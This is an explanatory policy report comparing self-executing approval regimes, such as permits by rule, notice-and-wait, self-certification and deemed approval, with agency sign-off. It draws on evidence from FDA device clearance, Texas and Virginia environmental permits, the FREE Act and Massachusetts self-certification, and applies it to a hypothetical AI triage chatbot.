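# Self-executing approval for AI deployment: how well such rules have worked elsewhere and in AI

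## What a self-executing approval is

A self-executing approval is permission that takes effect when a company meets conditions set in advance, with no agency decision on the individual case. Lawmakers can use one to let a company deploy an AI system once it meets the conditions, instead of making it wait for an agency to decide. Legislatures and agencies have used such rules for decades, mostly outside AI, including for rainwater runoff from building sites. Self-executing approval is faster, but a product may reach the public before anyone outside the company has looked at it.

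There are several arrangements between requiring a company to wait for approval and letting it go ahead without approval, and people arguing about AI law often confuse them. A hypothetical triage chatbot helps to distinguish them. It asks patients about their symptoms and tells them to call an ambulance, see a doctor this week or stay at home. Its worst error is telling someone with a heart attack to stay at home. In this example, lawmakers can put the chatbot under any rule they like, regardless of which laws would cover it today.

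### From sign-off to publication

The options, from the most work for the agency to the least:

| Rule | Who decides, and when | If the agency stays silent | What a violation consists of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency sign-off | The agency, before launch, on the merits of this product | The company waits and pays for the delay | Launching without approval, or breaking its terms |
| Clearance | The agency, before launch, on whether the product matches one already on sale | The company waits and pays for the delay | Launching without the order, or making a significant change without a new one |
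| Notice and wait | The company files; the agency has a fixed period in which to object | The company launches, and the public bears the risk of an unread file | Launching early or over an objection, or filing false information |
| Permit by rule | The agency, once, when it writes the conditions; the company then judges whether it fits them | The company carries on, and the public bears the risk of a misfit | Operating outside the conditions, or certifying falsely |
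| Self-certification | The company, before launch, by signing a statement | The company carries on, and the public bears the risk of a wrong statement | Signing a false statement, or selling a product that falls short of the standard |
| Duty to publish | The company alone | Nothing changes | Failing to publish, or publishing something false |

Under agency sign-off, the chatbot's developer would file its evidence and wait. Officials might ask for a clinical study of how many emergencies the chatbot misses, and might still refuse after reading it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles the riskiest medical devices this way. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) explains that the maker needs a clinical trial to give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. A statutory deadline doesn't necessarily shorten the wait. The FDA once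 had 180 days to review a petition for a new food-packaging material, but it lacked the staff and money, so manufacturers waited two to four years on average, according to *Fathoming Food Packaging Regulation Revisited*, an article on a packaging-law site.

Clearance depends on the narrower question of whether the new product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, called the "predicate". The developer would pick an older symptom checker and show that its chatbot has the same intended use. If the technology differs, the developer would also have to show that the difference raises no new kind of safety question and that the chatbot is as safe and effective as the older product. The developer could easily fail to show this if the chatbot is built on a language model and the predicate is a fixed questionnaire.

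The FDA's 510(k) route is not self-executing today, although people often cite it as if it were. Its official name, "premarket notification", and its origin as a ninety-day notice add to the confusion. FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k)* states that a company may not market the device until it receives an order finding it substantially equivalent. The agency usually decides within 90 days, but if it misses that target, the company still has to wait for the order. After 100 days, as the agency counts them, the company gets written feedback on what is holding up the decision and an estimated finishing date, according to FDA's *510(k) Submission Process*. Even after a device is cleared, presenting the clearance as official approval is misbranding under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012).

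The confusion matters for AI because the 510(k) route is repeatedly suggested as a template. *Food and Drug Regulation* (2024), from NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, suggests that premarket notification could be instructive for limited-risk AI systems. It correctly mentions that the route includes FDA review. If a legislature adopted "premarket notification" for AI and expected approval to be automatic, developers would still have to wait for an agency to review their systems.

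The FDA has a notice-and-wait rule for the same packaging materials that once waited years. Under the statute, as quoted in FDA (2002), a notification "shall become effective 120 days after" the agency receives it. If the FDA raises no written safety objection in that time, the company may sell from day 121, according to the law firm Keller and Heckman's *Brief Tutorial US Food Contact Notification System*. The firm adds that officials can in effect gain more time by declaring the filing incomplete. Under such a rule, the chatbot's developer would send in its test results and launch on day 121 if it heard nothing, whether officials had judged the file sound or had never opened it. Deemed approval has the same result, but it arises where the law requires a decision and treats a missed deadline as approval.

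Under a permit by rule, officials set the conditions for approval in advance, in a regulation. The regulation might cover only chatbots for adults, require them to send every report of chest pain to an emergency line, cap the share of emergencies they may miss on a public test, and require the developer to keep logs. A developer that meets the conditions certifies that it does and can then start. One that wants to serve children has to apply in the ordinary way. A general permit is similar, but the agency issues one permit for a whole class of activity and individual operators join it, often by filing a short notice. In practice, people use these terms loosely. *Full Responsibility and Expedited Enforcement (FREE) Act*, a summary of a bill in Congress from Rep. Maloy's office, includes a 30-day window for objections in its "permit by rule," which makes it partly notice and wait.

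Self-certification overlaps with a permit by rule, since companies usually sign something under both. Under a permit by rule, the company vouches that its activity belongs to a class the agency has already judged acceptable, whereas under self-certification it vouches that its product meets a standard. That standard could be exact, such as a miss rate, or loose, such as "adequate accuracy". The chatbot's developer would run the tests, sign, and keep the file in case an inspector asked for it. Lawmakers can also require an outside laboratory to sign (third-party certification), though the developer would usually pay the laboratory.

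A duty to publish is lighter still. The developer must post an account of how it tested the chatbot and what it found. A developer whose chatbot missed half of all heart attacks would comply if it reported that result honestly.

Permit by rule and self-certification are fully self-executing. Notice and wait is partly self-executing, because permission takes effect automatically unless an official stops it. A bare duty to publish involves no approval, but it belongs in the range because lawmakers weigh it against the others.

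### General and specific permits

Legal scholars have a theory of when each kind of rule makes sense, which grew out of a dispute over permits. In the 1990s the law professor Richard Epstein attacked the whole practice of banning an activity by statute and then leaving officials to license it, calling it a "racket". In *The Permit Power Revisited*, Biber and Ruhl (2014) conceded that the power is vast and open to abuse, but argued that Epstein had caricatured it and that much of what he disliked belongs to one kind of permit. *Designing Federal Permitting Programs* (2015), a recommendation from ACUS, the body that advises US federal agencies on procedure, distinguishes the same two kinds. Agencies grant general permits "so long as certain requirements are met", while specific permits involve "fact-intensive, case-by-case determinations". An activity under a general permit may go ahead unless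 the agency withdraws permission, whereas one that needs a specific permit must wait until the agency grants it.

General permits still take a lot of work, most of it before anyone uses them. In a condensed version of the article, Biber and Ruhl (2016) write that the agency usually has to make findings about the harm the whole class of activity is likely to do, take public comment, and be ready to defend the result in court. Users may then only need to read and follow the conditions. A specific-permit system takes less work to set up, but officials have to repeat the analysis for every applicant. To write a general permit for triage chatbots, officials would have to decide what rate of missed emergencies is tolerable before seeing most of the products, so they would already need to know a good deal about triage chatbots.

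Biber and Ruhl base the default on how much harm the activity can do, counting many small instances together, and how much one instance differs from the next, which they call variance. They recommend general permits where both are low, specific permits where both are high, and something intermediate in mixed cases. They reason that case-by-case review costs money and is worthwhile only if adjusting the terms to the case changes the outcome. They also list reasons to lean further toward general permits, such as sparing small firms the fixed cost of an application, and warn against doing so for political convenience alone.

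By that test, a chatbot that books appointments is a good candidate for a general permit, but the triage chatbot isn't. A missed heart attack is a grave harm, and the same underlying model could behave quite differently in a pharmacy's app than in an emergency department, because the patients and the staff around to catch its mistakes would be different.

Biber and Ruhl also warn that if a general permit requires no notice, the agency doesn't know who is using it or whom to inspect. Officials can require notice, then data, then a closer review of each project. But if they go too far, a court may find that the agency is really making individual decisions and must follow the procedures for those.

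Some of the published replies came from people who had run such systems. In *Comment on The Permit Power Revisited* (2016), Benn and Fewell, both former senior officials in the water office of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), largely agreed with the theory. They reported that about 775 general permits for water pollution covered some 684,500 permit holders, compared with roughly 46,700 individual permits, which typically took six months or longer to obtain. They accepted that general permit holders are more likely to escape enforcement because there are so many of them, but pointed out that the civil and criminal penalties are the same. In 2008 the government brought a $4.3 million action against four of the largest US home builders over a general permit for construction sites. The case shows that general permits do not confer immunity, but it tells us little about builders who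 were never inspected.

Biber and Ruhl also faced the objection that general permits are hard to write and still open to dispute. One text has to fit a large, varied group and satisfy every relevant statute, including the Endangered Species Act, and an opponent can challenge the whole class in a single lawsuit. The EPA's 2003 permit for stormwater from construction sites survived a challenge in a federal appeals court, but a court sent its 2013 permit for ships' ballast water back to the agency. Industry groups sued over the 2000 permit for industrial stormwater, and environmental groups sued over the 2015 one. *General Permits*, another of the replies, describes a challenge by conservation groups to a nationwide permit for seawalls and other shoreline structures, even though that permit mostly covers only walls shorter than 500 feet that leave wetlands undisturbed. A general permit spares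 each user a delay, but drafting it and defending it in court can take years at the start.

### Time, compliance and harm

We can compare these rules by how much time they save, what share of companies obey them (the compliance rate), and how much harm follows. All three figures exist for at least some programs, but any of them can be misleading.

The time saved depends on the baseline. The 120-day packaging notice saves two months compared with the old 180-day deadline, but between 20 and 44 months compared with the two to four years that petitions actually took. Official targets can also understate the calendar time. The FDA's target for a 510(k) decision is 90 "FDA days", which exclude time on hold while the company answers questions. One such hold can last 180 days, so a decision that meets the target can arrive 270 calendar days after filing. And if simple cases take the fast route while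 hard ones take the slow route, comparing averages will overstate the time the rule saves, because the simple cases would have been quicker anyway.

Agencies often can't calculate a compliance rate because they don't know how many entities their rules cover. EPA Office of Inspector General's *Limited Knowledge of the Universe of Regulated Entities* (2005) examined six EPA programs and found that the enforcement office could not determine overall compliance in five of them, because it didn't know who was subject to the rules. The office estimated a total of about 41 million entities, with some double counting, but had only about 1.6 million in its databases. The stormwater program is especially relevant to self-executing rules because states mostly use general permits for it. The EPA estimated that there were 380,000 stormwater permits and had 41,613 in its database. Staff told the inspectors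 that noncompliance was high but could not give a rate. For the sixth program, community drinking water, the EPA did calculate rates, but it used incomplete records that understated the violations.

Even if the figures counted everyone, inspectors would still check only some facilities. *Permitting and Compliance Monitoring Activities for Major Programs* (2025), from ECOS, the association of state environmental agencies, reports that 16,108 of 64,864 facilities, about a quarter, had a full compliance evaluation for air pollution. Unless officials picked that quarter at random, its results don't describe the rest. EPA staff told the Inspector General that they were keeping some figures private because what inspectors find overstates the general level of violation, since they go where they suspect trouble.

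The way inspectors choose sites can greatly distort the measured violation rate. Suppose 1,000 clinics run triage chatbots and 100 of them break the rules. Inspectors visit 50 clinics in response to complaints and find that 30 are breaking the rules. The violation rate is 60% among inspected clinics but 10% among all clinics. The measured rate can also be too low if inspectors mostly visit large firms with compliance departments.

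Harm is the most important measure and the hardest to get right. The FDA receives more than two million reports a year of deaths, injuries and malfunctions that people suspect a medical device caused, according to its *MDR Data Files*. But in *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience*, which describes the database, the FDA warns that the reports alone can't establish how often something goes wrong or whether one device is worse than another. Many events go unreported, and nobody knows how often people use each device.

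Recalls look like firmer evidence, but researchers who used them to compare the 510(k) route with full premarket approval got opposite results. Dubin and colleagues followed 28,556 devices that reached the US market between 2008 and 2017. Devices cleared through 510(k) made up 97% of those recalled, but 99% of the total. After adjusting for time on the market, fully approved devices had 2.7 times the risk of recall, and 7.3 times the risk of the most serious kind. *Recall Rates of Total Knee Arthroplasty Devices* summarises an earlier analysis by Day and colleagues, which found that companies recalled cleared devices 11.5 times as often as approved ones.

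Most of the gap probably comes from the denominator, the number of approvals. The earlier work used a count of 19,139 full approvals over 21 years, or about 900 a year, while Dubin and colleagues count 31 a year. The difference is probably due to "supplements", which makers of approved devices file for new labels or altered parts. Dubin and colleagues excluded these and suspect that earlier researchers counted each one as a device. Their own method is also biased, because it counts a recall that stems from a supplement against the original device, which may have dozens of supplements.

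Even a perfect count of recalls would not show that full approval makes devices dangerous. The FDA sends riskier devices, such as pacemakers, down the strict route and safer ones, such as powered wheelchairs, down the lighter, faster one. Fully approved devices also more often face follow-up studies that find faults. Lawmakers need to know how the same triage chatbot would fare under each rule, but they can't learn this from recall figures because each device in the data took only one route.

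## Environmental permits by rule

Texas and Virginia both have environmental "permits by rule", but the procedures have little in common. An oil and gas site in Texas that meets the conditions already has its permit, while a solar developer in Virginia has to prepare a long application, collect public comments and wait for written permission. Someone who proposes a permit by rule for AI could mean either procedure.

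### Texas oil and gas sites

Oil and gas sites need permission to release pollutants into the air, and Texas grants much of it by regulation. *Air PBR 106.352*, from the state's environmental agency (TCEQ), covers facilities that handle oil, gas and the water that comes up with them. A facility has its permit if it meets both the general conditions for the state's air permits by rule and the specific conditions for oil and gas.

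The operator first calculates what the site will emit, which takes some chemistry. For example, oil gives off gas when its pressure drops on the way into a storage tank, and tanker trucks release vapor as they load. TCEQ supplies an emissions spreadsheet and guidance on each of these sources, but the operator enters the figures and judges whether the site qualifies. A site that doesn't qualify needs another kind of permit.

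An operator whose site qualifies either registers it through TCEQ's online system or claims the permit without registering. Under the state's air rules, a site that handles sour gas, which contains toxic hydrogen sulfide, generally has to be registered before it starts operating. Operators of many other sites can claim the permit without filing anything, as long as they keep records showing that the sites qualify. Different requirements apply in the Barnett Shale, a gas field around Fort Worth. TCEQ requires a certification only in certain cases. The operator typically certifies the site's maximum emission rates, which then become enforceable limits.

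For a site that only has to keep records, a permit by rule is about as close to fully self-executing as a permit gets. The operator doesn't have to wait, and no official looks at the site unless an inspector visits.

The drawback is that the agency may not know where the sites are, as Biber and Ruhl warned. TCEQ seems to have had this problem in the Barnett Shale. It required existing facilities in 15 counties there to send in a "historical notification", which it presumably wouldn't have needed if it had a full list of sites. In October 2012, the agency extended the January 2013 deadline by two years.

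A compliance rate based on registrations would leave out the unregistered sites too. It would probably overstate compliance, since operators who register are likely to be more careful than those who don't.

Agency sign-off doesn't guarantee a full list either. Companies in Texas need a case-by-case exception from a different agency, the Railroad Commission, to flare (burn off) gas for long periods. Earthworks, an environmental group, reported that 69 to 84% of the flares it examined had no exception. The commission disputes this, and the figure doesn't measure compliance with TCEQ's permits by rule. But it suggests that some companies also ignore rules that require them to ask first.

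### Virginia solar farms

Virginia's permit by rule for "small" solar projects covers some very large ones, up to 150 megawatts. The procedure in the Virginia Administrative Code's *Application for permit by rule for small solar energy projects* applies to projects that have a capacity of more than 5 megawatts and disturb more than 10 acres. Rolband (2024), in *Utility Scale Solar Issues in VA*, a slide deck by the director of the state's Department of Environmental Quality, estimated that 30,000 megawatts of solar would take up 317,000 acres. At that rate, a 150-megawatt project would cover about 1,600 acres.

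The developer of such a project goes through these steps:

1. It sends the department a notice of intent, with copies to the locality's chief administrator and chief elected official, at least 90 days before public comment begins.
2. It studies the site. It looks up known wildlife within two miles, has a qualified professional survey old buildings and archaeological remains, and maps rare species, prime farm soil and forest. Collecting wildlife data on the site can take up to 12 months.
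3. If the studies point to significant harm, it writes a mitigation plan, which becomes an enforceable part of the permit.
4. It gathers certifications. The local government certifies that the project complies with its land-use rules, and a licensed engineer certifies the capacity and the design. The developer certifies, among other things, that it has told the department it has obtained, applied for or intends to apply for the other environmental permits it needs.
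5. It gives the public 30 days to comment, then sends the department a summary of the comments and its replies.
6. A responsible person signs the application under penalty of law, and the department has 90 days to consult five other state agencies and decide whether the application is complete.

To find an application "complete", the department must decide that it meets the requirements of the regulation, not just that every form is there. If it does, the department writes to the developer, who may then build and operate the plant. If it doesn't, the department lists the deficiencies, and the developer can fix them and wait up to 60 days for another answer. Silence doesn't count as approval under the section that sets these deadlines, so a developer that hears nothing has to keep waiting.

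Virginia's approach differs from ordinary agency sign-off mainly because the state decided many questions in advance. A project has a significant adverse impact if it would disturb more than 10 acres of prime farm soil or more than 50 acres of contiguous forest. For each acre of prime soil disturbed, the developer must protect another through a conservation easement, with partial credit for preserving soil on the site. In certain coastal bird zones, the developer pays $1,000 per megawatt toward research, or $150,000 for the largest projects. A developer can work out most of this from maps before buying any land.

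Other parts still require judgments on which competent officials could disagree. Officials have to decide whether a project would "diminish significantly" any aspect of a historic site's integrity. If threatened or endangered wildlife lives on the site, the developer must take "all reasonable measures" to avoid harming the animals, or explain why it can't and why its alternatives are reasonable.

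Virginia's process also keeps much of the delay. The notice period, the comment period and the department's review total 210 days if the department uses all its time, and the wildlife study may add to that. By the definitions used for the chatbot, Virginia's process is agency sign-off with unusually specific criteria. It may well be quicker and more predictable than an open-ended review, but good results there wouldn't show that companies can safely approve themselves.

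### Erosion on building sites

State inspectors have checked how solar developers behave during construction, but under separate erosion and stormwater rules. These rules apply because clearing hundreds of acres exposes soil, which rain washes into streams. Builders usually get stormwater permission through a general permit. Under the US Environmental Protection Agency's version, a builder that disturbs an acre or more writes a plan for controlling runoff and files a notice, and coverage normally begins 14 days later. Most states, including Virginia, run their own programs.

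In March 2023 Virginia's inspectors visited 39 solar sites. Rolband (2023), in *Regulatory Issues*, reported that 9 had no issues, 21 needed corrective action, 8 received warning letters and 1 received a notice of violation. So 30 of the sites, or 77%, had problems. These breaches concern erosion and stormwater, so we can't tell from them whether developers met the permit by rule's own conditions, such as protecting farmland or wildlife. The inspected sites also predate the 2025 amendments that added several of the steps above.

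At the time, Virginia had 124 permitted utility-scale solar projects, and the department itself ran the stormwater program for 77 of them. Rolband also adds the 30 inspected sites with problems to 23 sites with final or pending consent orders, which are settlements that commit a company to fixing its violations. He gets 53 of 77, or "at least 69%". That total is correct only if no site is in both groups. If all 23 were also among the 30, the share would be 39%. The true figure could also be higher than 69%, because some of the 77 sites may have had problems that nobody had looked for.

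Rolband doesn't explain how inspectors chose the 39 sites, so the 77% may not hold for the rest. The count also covers only permitted projects, leaving out builders who never applied. Operators who never file are a particular worry with stormwater general permits, since the EPA's database didn't even include most of the permits that the agency thought existed in 2005.

The 2024 slides give a later noncompliance rate of 33% across 838 sites. Rolband doesn't specify what kind of sites these were, but they were probably construction sites of all kinds, since Virginia had permitted only 124 large solar projects a year earlier. If so, whether solar builders did worse than builders in general depends on what counts as noncompliance. The solar rate is 77%, more than twice the 33%, if a request for corrective action counts, but only 23% (9 of 39) if noncompliance means a warning letter or something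 worse.

The 2024 figures also vary widely by region, from 10% in Tidewater to 67% in the Northern region. Steeper land, different soil or stricter inspectors could explain some of this variation. Because the cause is unknown, a statewide average is a poor benchmark for solar.

The rule that causes the most trouble requires builders to stabilize bare soil, usually by planting something, within seven days after any part of the site reaches its final grade. Rolband calls it the biggest erosion and stormwater issue in the state. Ground cover can cut the potential for erosion by more than 90%. Builders can understand this rule without a lawyer, and an inspector can see a bare hillside from the road. Precise conditions make violations easy to recognize, but they don't ensure that builders comply.

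A recent case in Halifax County shows how long enforcement can take. In June 2026 the news site Cardinal News reported that Virginia had ordered the company behind a 75-megawatt plant, Alton Post Office Solar, to pay a civil penalty of $106,288. The state alleged malfunctioning silt fences, large areas of unstabilized dirt and poorly maintained sediment basins. Officials first sent a warning in May 2024, and the plant began operating that November. Inspectors visited at least six times through March 2026. The state issued a notice of violation in November 2025, and a representative of the developer, Urban Grid, signed the order in May 2026, two years after the warning. The order was open for public comment until July 15 and gave the company until August 31 to finish the repairs.

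Urban Grid told Cardinal News that it had made substantial progress and that a tropical storm in July 2025 had contributed to the problems. But the warning came more than a year before the storm, so the storm can't explain it. State officials wrote that the company "knew or should have known" about the requirements and had delayed without justification.

About $24,000 of the penalty is the state's estimate of what the company gained by not complying. The whole penalty is more than four times that gain, but a developer that put its chance of being caught and penalized below about 23% would still expect to come out ahead, leaving aside repair costs and any damage to its reputation. Six-figure penalties are also uncommon in Virginia, according to Cardinal News. Another developer, Energix, paid nearly $121,000 in 2025, the fourth year in a row that the state had cited it.

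### How much time a general permit saves

The best-known estimate of the time saved comes from federal wetlands permits. Putting dredged or fill material into protected waters requires permission from the US Army Corps of Engineers. A developer can apply for an individual permit or use a nationwide permit, which is a general permit for a particular kind of work. Eno Center for Transportation's *House Passes Broad Clean Water Act Changes* explains that the activities under a nationwide permit must be similar and cause only minimal environmental harm, separately and together.

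*The Economics of Environmental Regulation by Licensing* (Sunding and Zilberman, 2002) found that applicants took about 788 days on average to get an individual permit and about 313 days, or 60% less, to use a nationwide permit.

But the nationwide permit probably didn't save all of that time. Only projects with minimal effects qualify, and these tend to be small. A homebuilder filling a corner of a wet field has less to design, fewer neighbors who might object and less damage to offset than a developer filling a large marsh, so the small project would have been quicker under either permit. If it would have taken 450 days with an individual permit, the nationwide permit would have saved 137 days, and the other 338 days of the gap would reflect the difference between the projects.

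A fairer test would compare projects just small enough for a nationwide permit with projects just too large for one. But developers can shrink a project to get under the limit, and those who do may be in more of a hurry or have better consultants, which could bias the comparison. Shrinking a project also leaves more of the wetland undisturbed, a benefit that a count of days doesn't capture.

Even using a nationwide permit took ten months. A developer with a general permit still has to design the project, show that it fits the permit and get any other permits it needs. The Eno Center for Transportation notes that transportation projects in or near water can need further permits from the Corps and the state. Likewise, an AI developer could have a self-executing approval under one law and still have to delay its launch because of another.

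### The FREE Act

Some members of Congress want to use permits by rule across the federal government. Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah introduced the Full Responsibility and Expedited Enforcement (FREE) Act in January 2025, and Senators Cynthia Lummis and Ted Budd introduced a companion bill.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 689* (2025) would first make every agency list its permits, describe how it reviews applications and estimate how long reviews take. For each type of permit, the agency would have to determine whether a permit by rule could replace all or part of the current system. It would have 12 months to set up the new process for the types where this is possible. For the others, it would have to explain in detail why not and suggest what could remove the obstacle. The first new permits could be about two years away, counting the time for White House guidance and the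 agency's report.

Under the new process, the agency would list every standard an applicant must meet. The applicant would certify that it meets each one, and attaching evidence would be optional. The agency could ask for documents and audit the claims. If it neither approved nor rejected a completed application within 180 days, the law would treat the permit as granted, according to both the bill and the section-by-section summary from Rep. Maloy's office. Despite its name, the FREE Act's permit by rule therefore combines self-certification with deemed approval. An applicant whose application the agency never reviewed would wait 180 days, while a Texas operator that only has to keep records could start the same day.

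The agency could reject an application only by identifying a standard the applicant failed to meet. It would first have to explain how to fix the problem and give the applicant a chance to do so. After granting a permit, it could still audit the holder, order corrections, or suspend or revoke the permit. The company could challenge any of these decisions in federal district court, where the agency would bear the burden of proof. If the agency lost and its position wasn't "substantially justified", it would also pay the company's legal fees.

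The sponsors argue that federal permitting is slow, expensive and unpredictable. In Office of Sen. Lummis' *Lummis Leads Legislation to Streamline Federal Permitting Process* (2025), Lummis says years-long waits discourage investment. Maloy adds that delays hit Utah especially hard because the federal government controls most of its land. Budd notes that President Trump directed agencies to consider permits by rule in an executive order on his first day in office, and wants Congress to make the policy permanent. The sponsors argue more generally in the bill's findings that officials do more good by pursuing companies that break the rules than by checking every applicant in advance. They also accuse agencies of sometimes using delay to discourage applicants, which a fixed deadline would make harder.

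The argument about enforcement is reasonable if the agency moves its staff from reviewing applications to inspecting sites. The bill allows audits but doesn't require a minimum number, so an agency could stop reviewing most applications, leave inspections as they are and still comply.

Officials also have an incentive to stay silent. If they object, they have to identify the failed standard, help the applicant meet it and possibly defend the decision in court, with the agency's budget at risk. They can avoid all of this by letting the 180 days run out, and if the project later causes harm, people outside the agency will bear most of it. The Virginia rules avoid this problem because the developer can't build until the department answers, but a slow department then holds up the project.

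The bill has agencies decide which permits to convert by determining whether a permit by rule "could" replace the current system, rather than by applying Biber and Ruhl's test of harm and variance. An agency would have to list the interests that each permit protects, and it could argue that a written standard can't protect them. It could also keep the old process alongside the new one, but the applicant would then choose between them. A company with a weak application would have good reason to choose the process in which it can get approval by waiting.

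If the FREE Act covered a federal permit for the triage chatbot, the developer could certify, without attaching test results, that the chatbot misses no more than the allowed share of heart attacks. Officials would have 180 days to request the results. The rule might work well if officials always requested them, or if they tested a good share of the chatbots themselves after launch. If they did neither, they would be relying only on the developer's certification.

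### The permitting law of December 2026

Congress passed a major permitting law, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, on December 1, 2026, but it took a different approach. Gearino and Lavelle (2026), in *Permitting Bill Clears Congress Amid Deep Divisions*, reported that the bill brought together advocates of clean energy and fossil fuels, while many environmental groups warned of disaster. President Trump signed it on December 3, according to Geman (2026), in *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill*.

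The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act doesn't appear to create a general system of permits by rule. No section title in the November substitute text, the U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), mentions one. Neither do the seven titles listed in the Congressional Research Service's summary of the bill as introduced, *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026).

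The bill could still contain a narrower provision under a general heading. One section covers permits for dredged or fill material, for which the Corps uses nationwide permits. ClearPath Action, which supports the bill, describes it in the summary *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (S. 5653)* (2026) as building on earlier House bills, including the PERMIT Act. The PERMIT Act would have created a nationwide permit by statute for pipelines, roads and other linear projects that fill less than three acres of protected waters.

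The new law mostly tries to make agencies and courts move faster. Geman reports that it limits lawsuits over permits and restricts the scope and length of environmental reviews. *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (Bookbinder, 2026), a memo criticizing the bill as introduced, describes how that version would have enforced its deadlines. Applicants could sue a late agency. Senior career officials responsible for the review would have to spend at least half their workweek fixing the delay, and the agency's head couldn't travel more than 25 miles on official business until the agency had finished.

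These penalties are odd, and Bookbinder doubts that they are all constitutional. But unlike deemed approval, they don't let a project go ahead because an agency missed its deadline. The project still has to wait, and officials are penalized for the delay. The public doesn't have to live with a project whose application nobody read, although officials who are desperate to finish may not read it carefully.

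The law also protects permits that agencies have already issued. Geman describes this as a priority for renewable energy groups and for Democrats upset by the barriers the Trump administration had put in their way. Bookbinder objects that the version introduced in September would have barred agencies from ever making a project's federal permits stricter and made the permits almost impossible to enforce. He opposed the bill, and the Senate rewrote it after his memo, so his reading may not fit the final law. But such protection would be especially risky for a permit by rule, because the agency relies on later audits to catch what it didn't check at the start. Under the FREE Act, an agency could suspend or revoke a permit at any time if it found the holder wasn't meeting the standards.

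## Self-certification with and without checks: Massachusetts small businesses and Energy Star

A company that approves itself may be mistaken or lying, and an agency may not find out unless it checks. In 1997 Massachusetts began having dry cleaners and photo processors certify that they followed environmental rules, and soon added printers. State inspectors visited random samples of these businesses to see how many complied. Until 2011, Energy Star, the US government's label for energy-efficient products, also relied mostly on companies' own statements, but officials rarely verified these statements before awarding the label.

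### How the Massachusetts program works

In the late 1980s Massachusetts was issuing hundreds of air pollution permits a year, and the backlog was holding up development. According to MassDEP's *Massachusetts Compliance Assurance Programs for Targeted Sectors* (2012), a slide deck from the state's environmental agency, officials replaced permits for common operations with clear standards that an inspector could check. The Environmental Results Program went further. It replaced some state permits with one set of standards for each industry, covering air, water and waste, and had each business certify every year whether it met them.

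The program probably reduced waiting less than this history suggests. EPA (2001) reported that the program eliminated a significant number of printers' permits, but that dry cleaners and photo processors had needed few. For those two industries, the main change was that the state started supervising shops it had barely known about. After a proper search, the state's lists grew from about 30 dry cleaners to about 600, from about 100 photo processors to about 500, and from about 250 printers to about 1,000, according to EPA's *ERP States Produce Results* (2007).

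Once the state has a list of businesses, inspectors visit a random sample before anyone certifies, to set a baseline. The state then provides a workbook that explains the rules in plain language and is closely linked to the questions on the certification form. It published a Korean version for dry cleaners because Koreans owned many of the shops. The owner or another senior official answers the questions and signs the form under penalty of perjury. Inspectors then visit a second random sample and compare what they see with the baseline and the forms.

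A business that is breaking a rule can admit it on the form. It then files a "return to compliance" plan, which sets out how and when it will fix the problem. States that run such programs generally don't punish businesses that report their own violations in good faith and correct them promptly. A Massachusetts dry cleaner therefore has less reason to lie than an applicant would under the FREE Act, which would require applicants to certify that they meet every standard. An applicant who admitted falling short could be denied the permit.

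### What the inspectors found

Because inspectors choose the businesses at random, the state can use the results to estimate compliance across a whole industry, which Virginia couldn't safely do with its 39 solar sites. EPA calculates that 50 random inspections are enough to estimate compliance to within about 12 percentage points in an industry of 200 facilities, and that 66 are enough in an industry of 20,000.

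Massachusetts inspectors also made targeted visits to businesses whose forms looked suspicious. Over four rounds of inspections in the three industries, 63% of targeted visits led to enforcement action, compared with 42% of random ones. If the state had made only targeted visits, it would have overstated the problem by half. But 42% is high, even if some of the violations were minor.

Results look much better on the state's preferred measure, the "group compliance score". This is the average percentage of the most important requirements that each inspected business meets. Photo processors went from 57% in 1997 to 98% in 2002, and dry cleaners from 84% to 98%. Printers scored 82% in 1998, 89% in 1999 and 86% in 2003.

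The score measures the average share of requirements that businesses meet, so a score of 98% doesn't mean that 98% of businesses comply fully. If 20 shops each miss one requirement out of ten, the group scores 90% even though none complies fully. The score also depends on which requirements count. EPA's *Appendix* (2007) shows that in 2002, when dry cleaners scored 98%, only 73% of the inspected shops checked for leaks every week and 62% recorded a required temperature reading. The score covered about 15 practices, and every inspected shop had already met five of them before the program began, so one or two weak results would hardly lower it. Some of the weak practices may not have counted at all.

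MassDEP gives separate results for individual practices at dry cleaners that use perchloroethylene ("perc"), a toxic solvent:

| Practice | 1997 | 2003 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording perc use every month | 26% | 63% | 61% |
| Checking for leaks every week | 32% | 68% | 64% |
| Checking the temperature at the end of a cycle | 17% | 78% | 51% |
| Keeping all records for three years | 17% | 71% | 49% |
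| Inspecting the waste storage area every week | 0% | 89% | 85% |
| Replacing seals and gaskets on time | over 90% | 100% | 98% |

Most of these practices had become far more common by 2003, but two of them then declined sharply. MassDEP nevertheless concludes that businesses maintained their performance. In 2008, after a decade of yearly certification, about half of the dry cleaners still weren't keeping all their records.

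Certification seems to work better for equipment than for habits. MassDEP reports that 99% of photo processors, dry cleaners and dentists had the right equipment. Dentists certify that they use a separator, a device that keeps mercury out of wastewater. Every dentist in the sample had bought a separator, although one dentist hadn't installed it. But only about 80% of the dentists were sending at least some of their mercury waste to an approved recycler. A dentist buys a separator once, whereas staff have to handle waste correctly every day, usually with no inspector present.

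It's also unclear how much of the improvement the program caused. In the first year, none of the 15 dry-cleaning indicators improved by a statistically significant amount. They rose by 5 percentage points on average, but this was due to a single indicator, which inspectors had measured at four shops before certification and ten afterwards. Without it, the average fell by 0.8 points.

The figures for pollution are also hard to interpret. Average perc emissions fell by 32% between the first and second certifications, but EPA based this on amounts that dry cleaners reported, which inspectors weren't checking against the shops' records. According to MassDEP's *Dry Cleaner Environmental Results Program* (2014), perc use per shop fell from 152 gallons in 1998 to 55 in 2014. Over the same period, dry cleaners were moving to other cleaning methods. Of the 27 new machines they installed in 2003, 22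 used perc, but none of the ten they installed in 2014 did. The program encouraged this shift, but some of it would probably have happened anyway.

The most useful comparison is with Michigan, where the law required an inspector to visit every dry cleaner every year. EPA compared random samples of dry cleaners from the two states on six air pollution requirements and found average compliance of 82% in both. Massachusetts used about 4.8 staff hours a year per dry cleaner, half of Michigan's 9.6. This suggests that certification with occasional random checks can work about as well as inspecting everyone. But the Massachusetts sample contained only 25 shops, so EPA could easily have missed a real difference.

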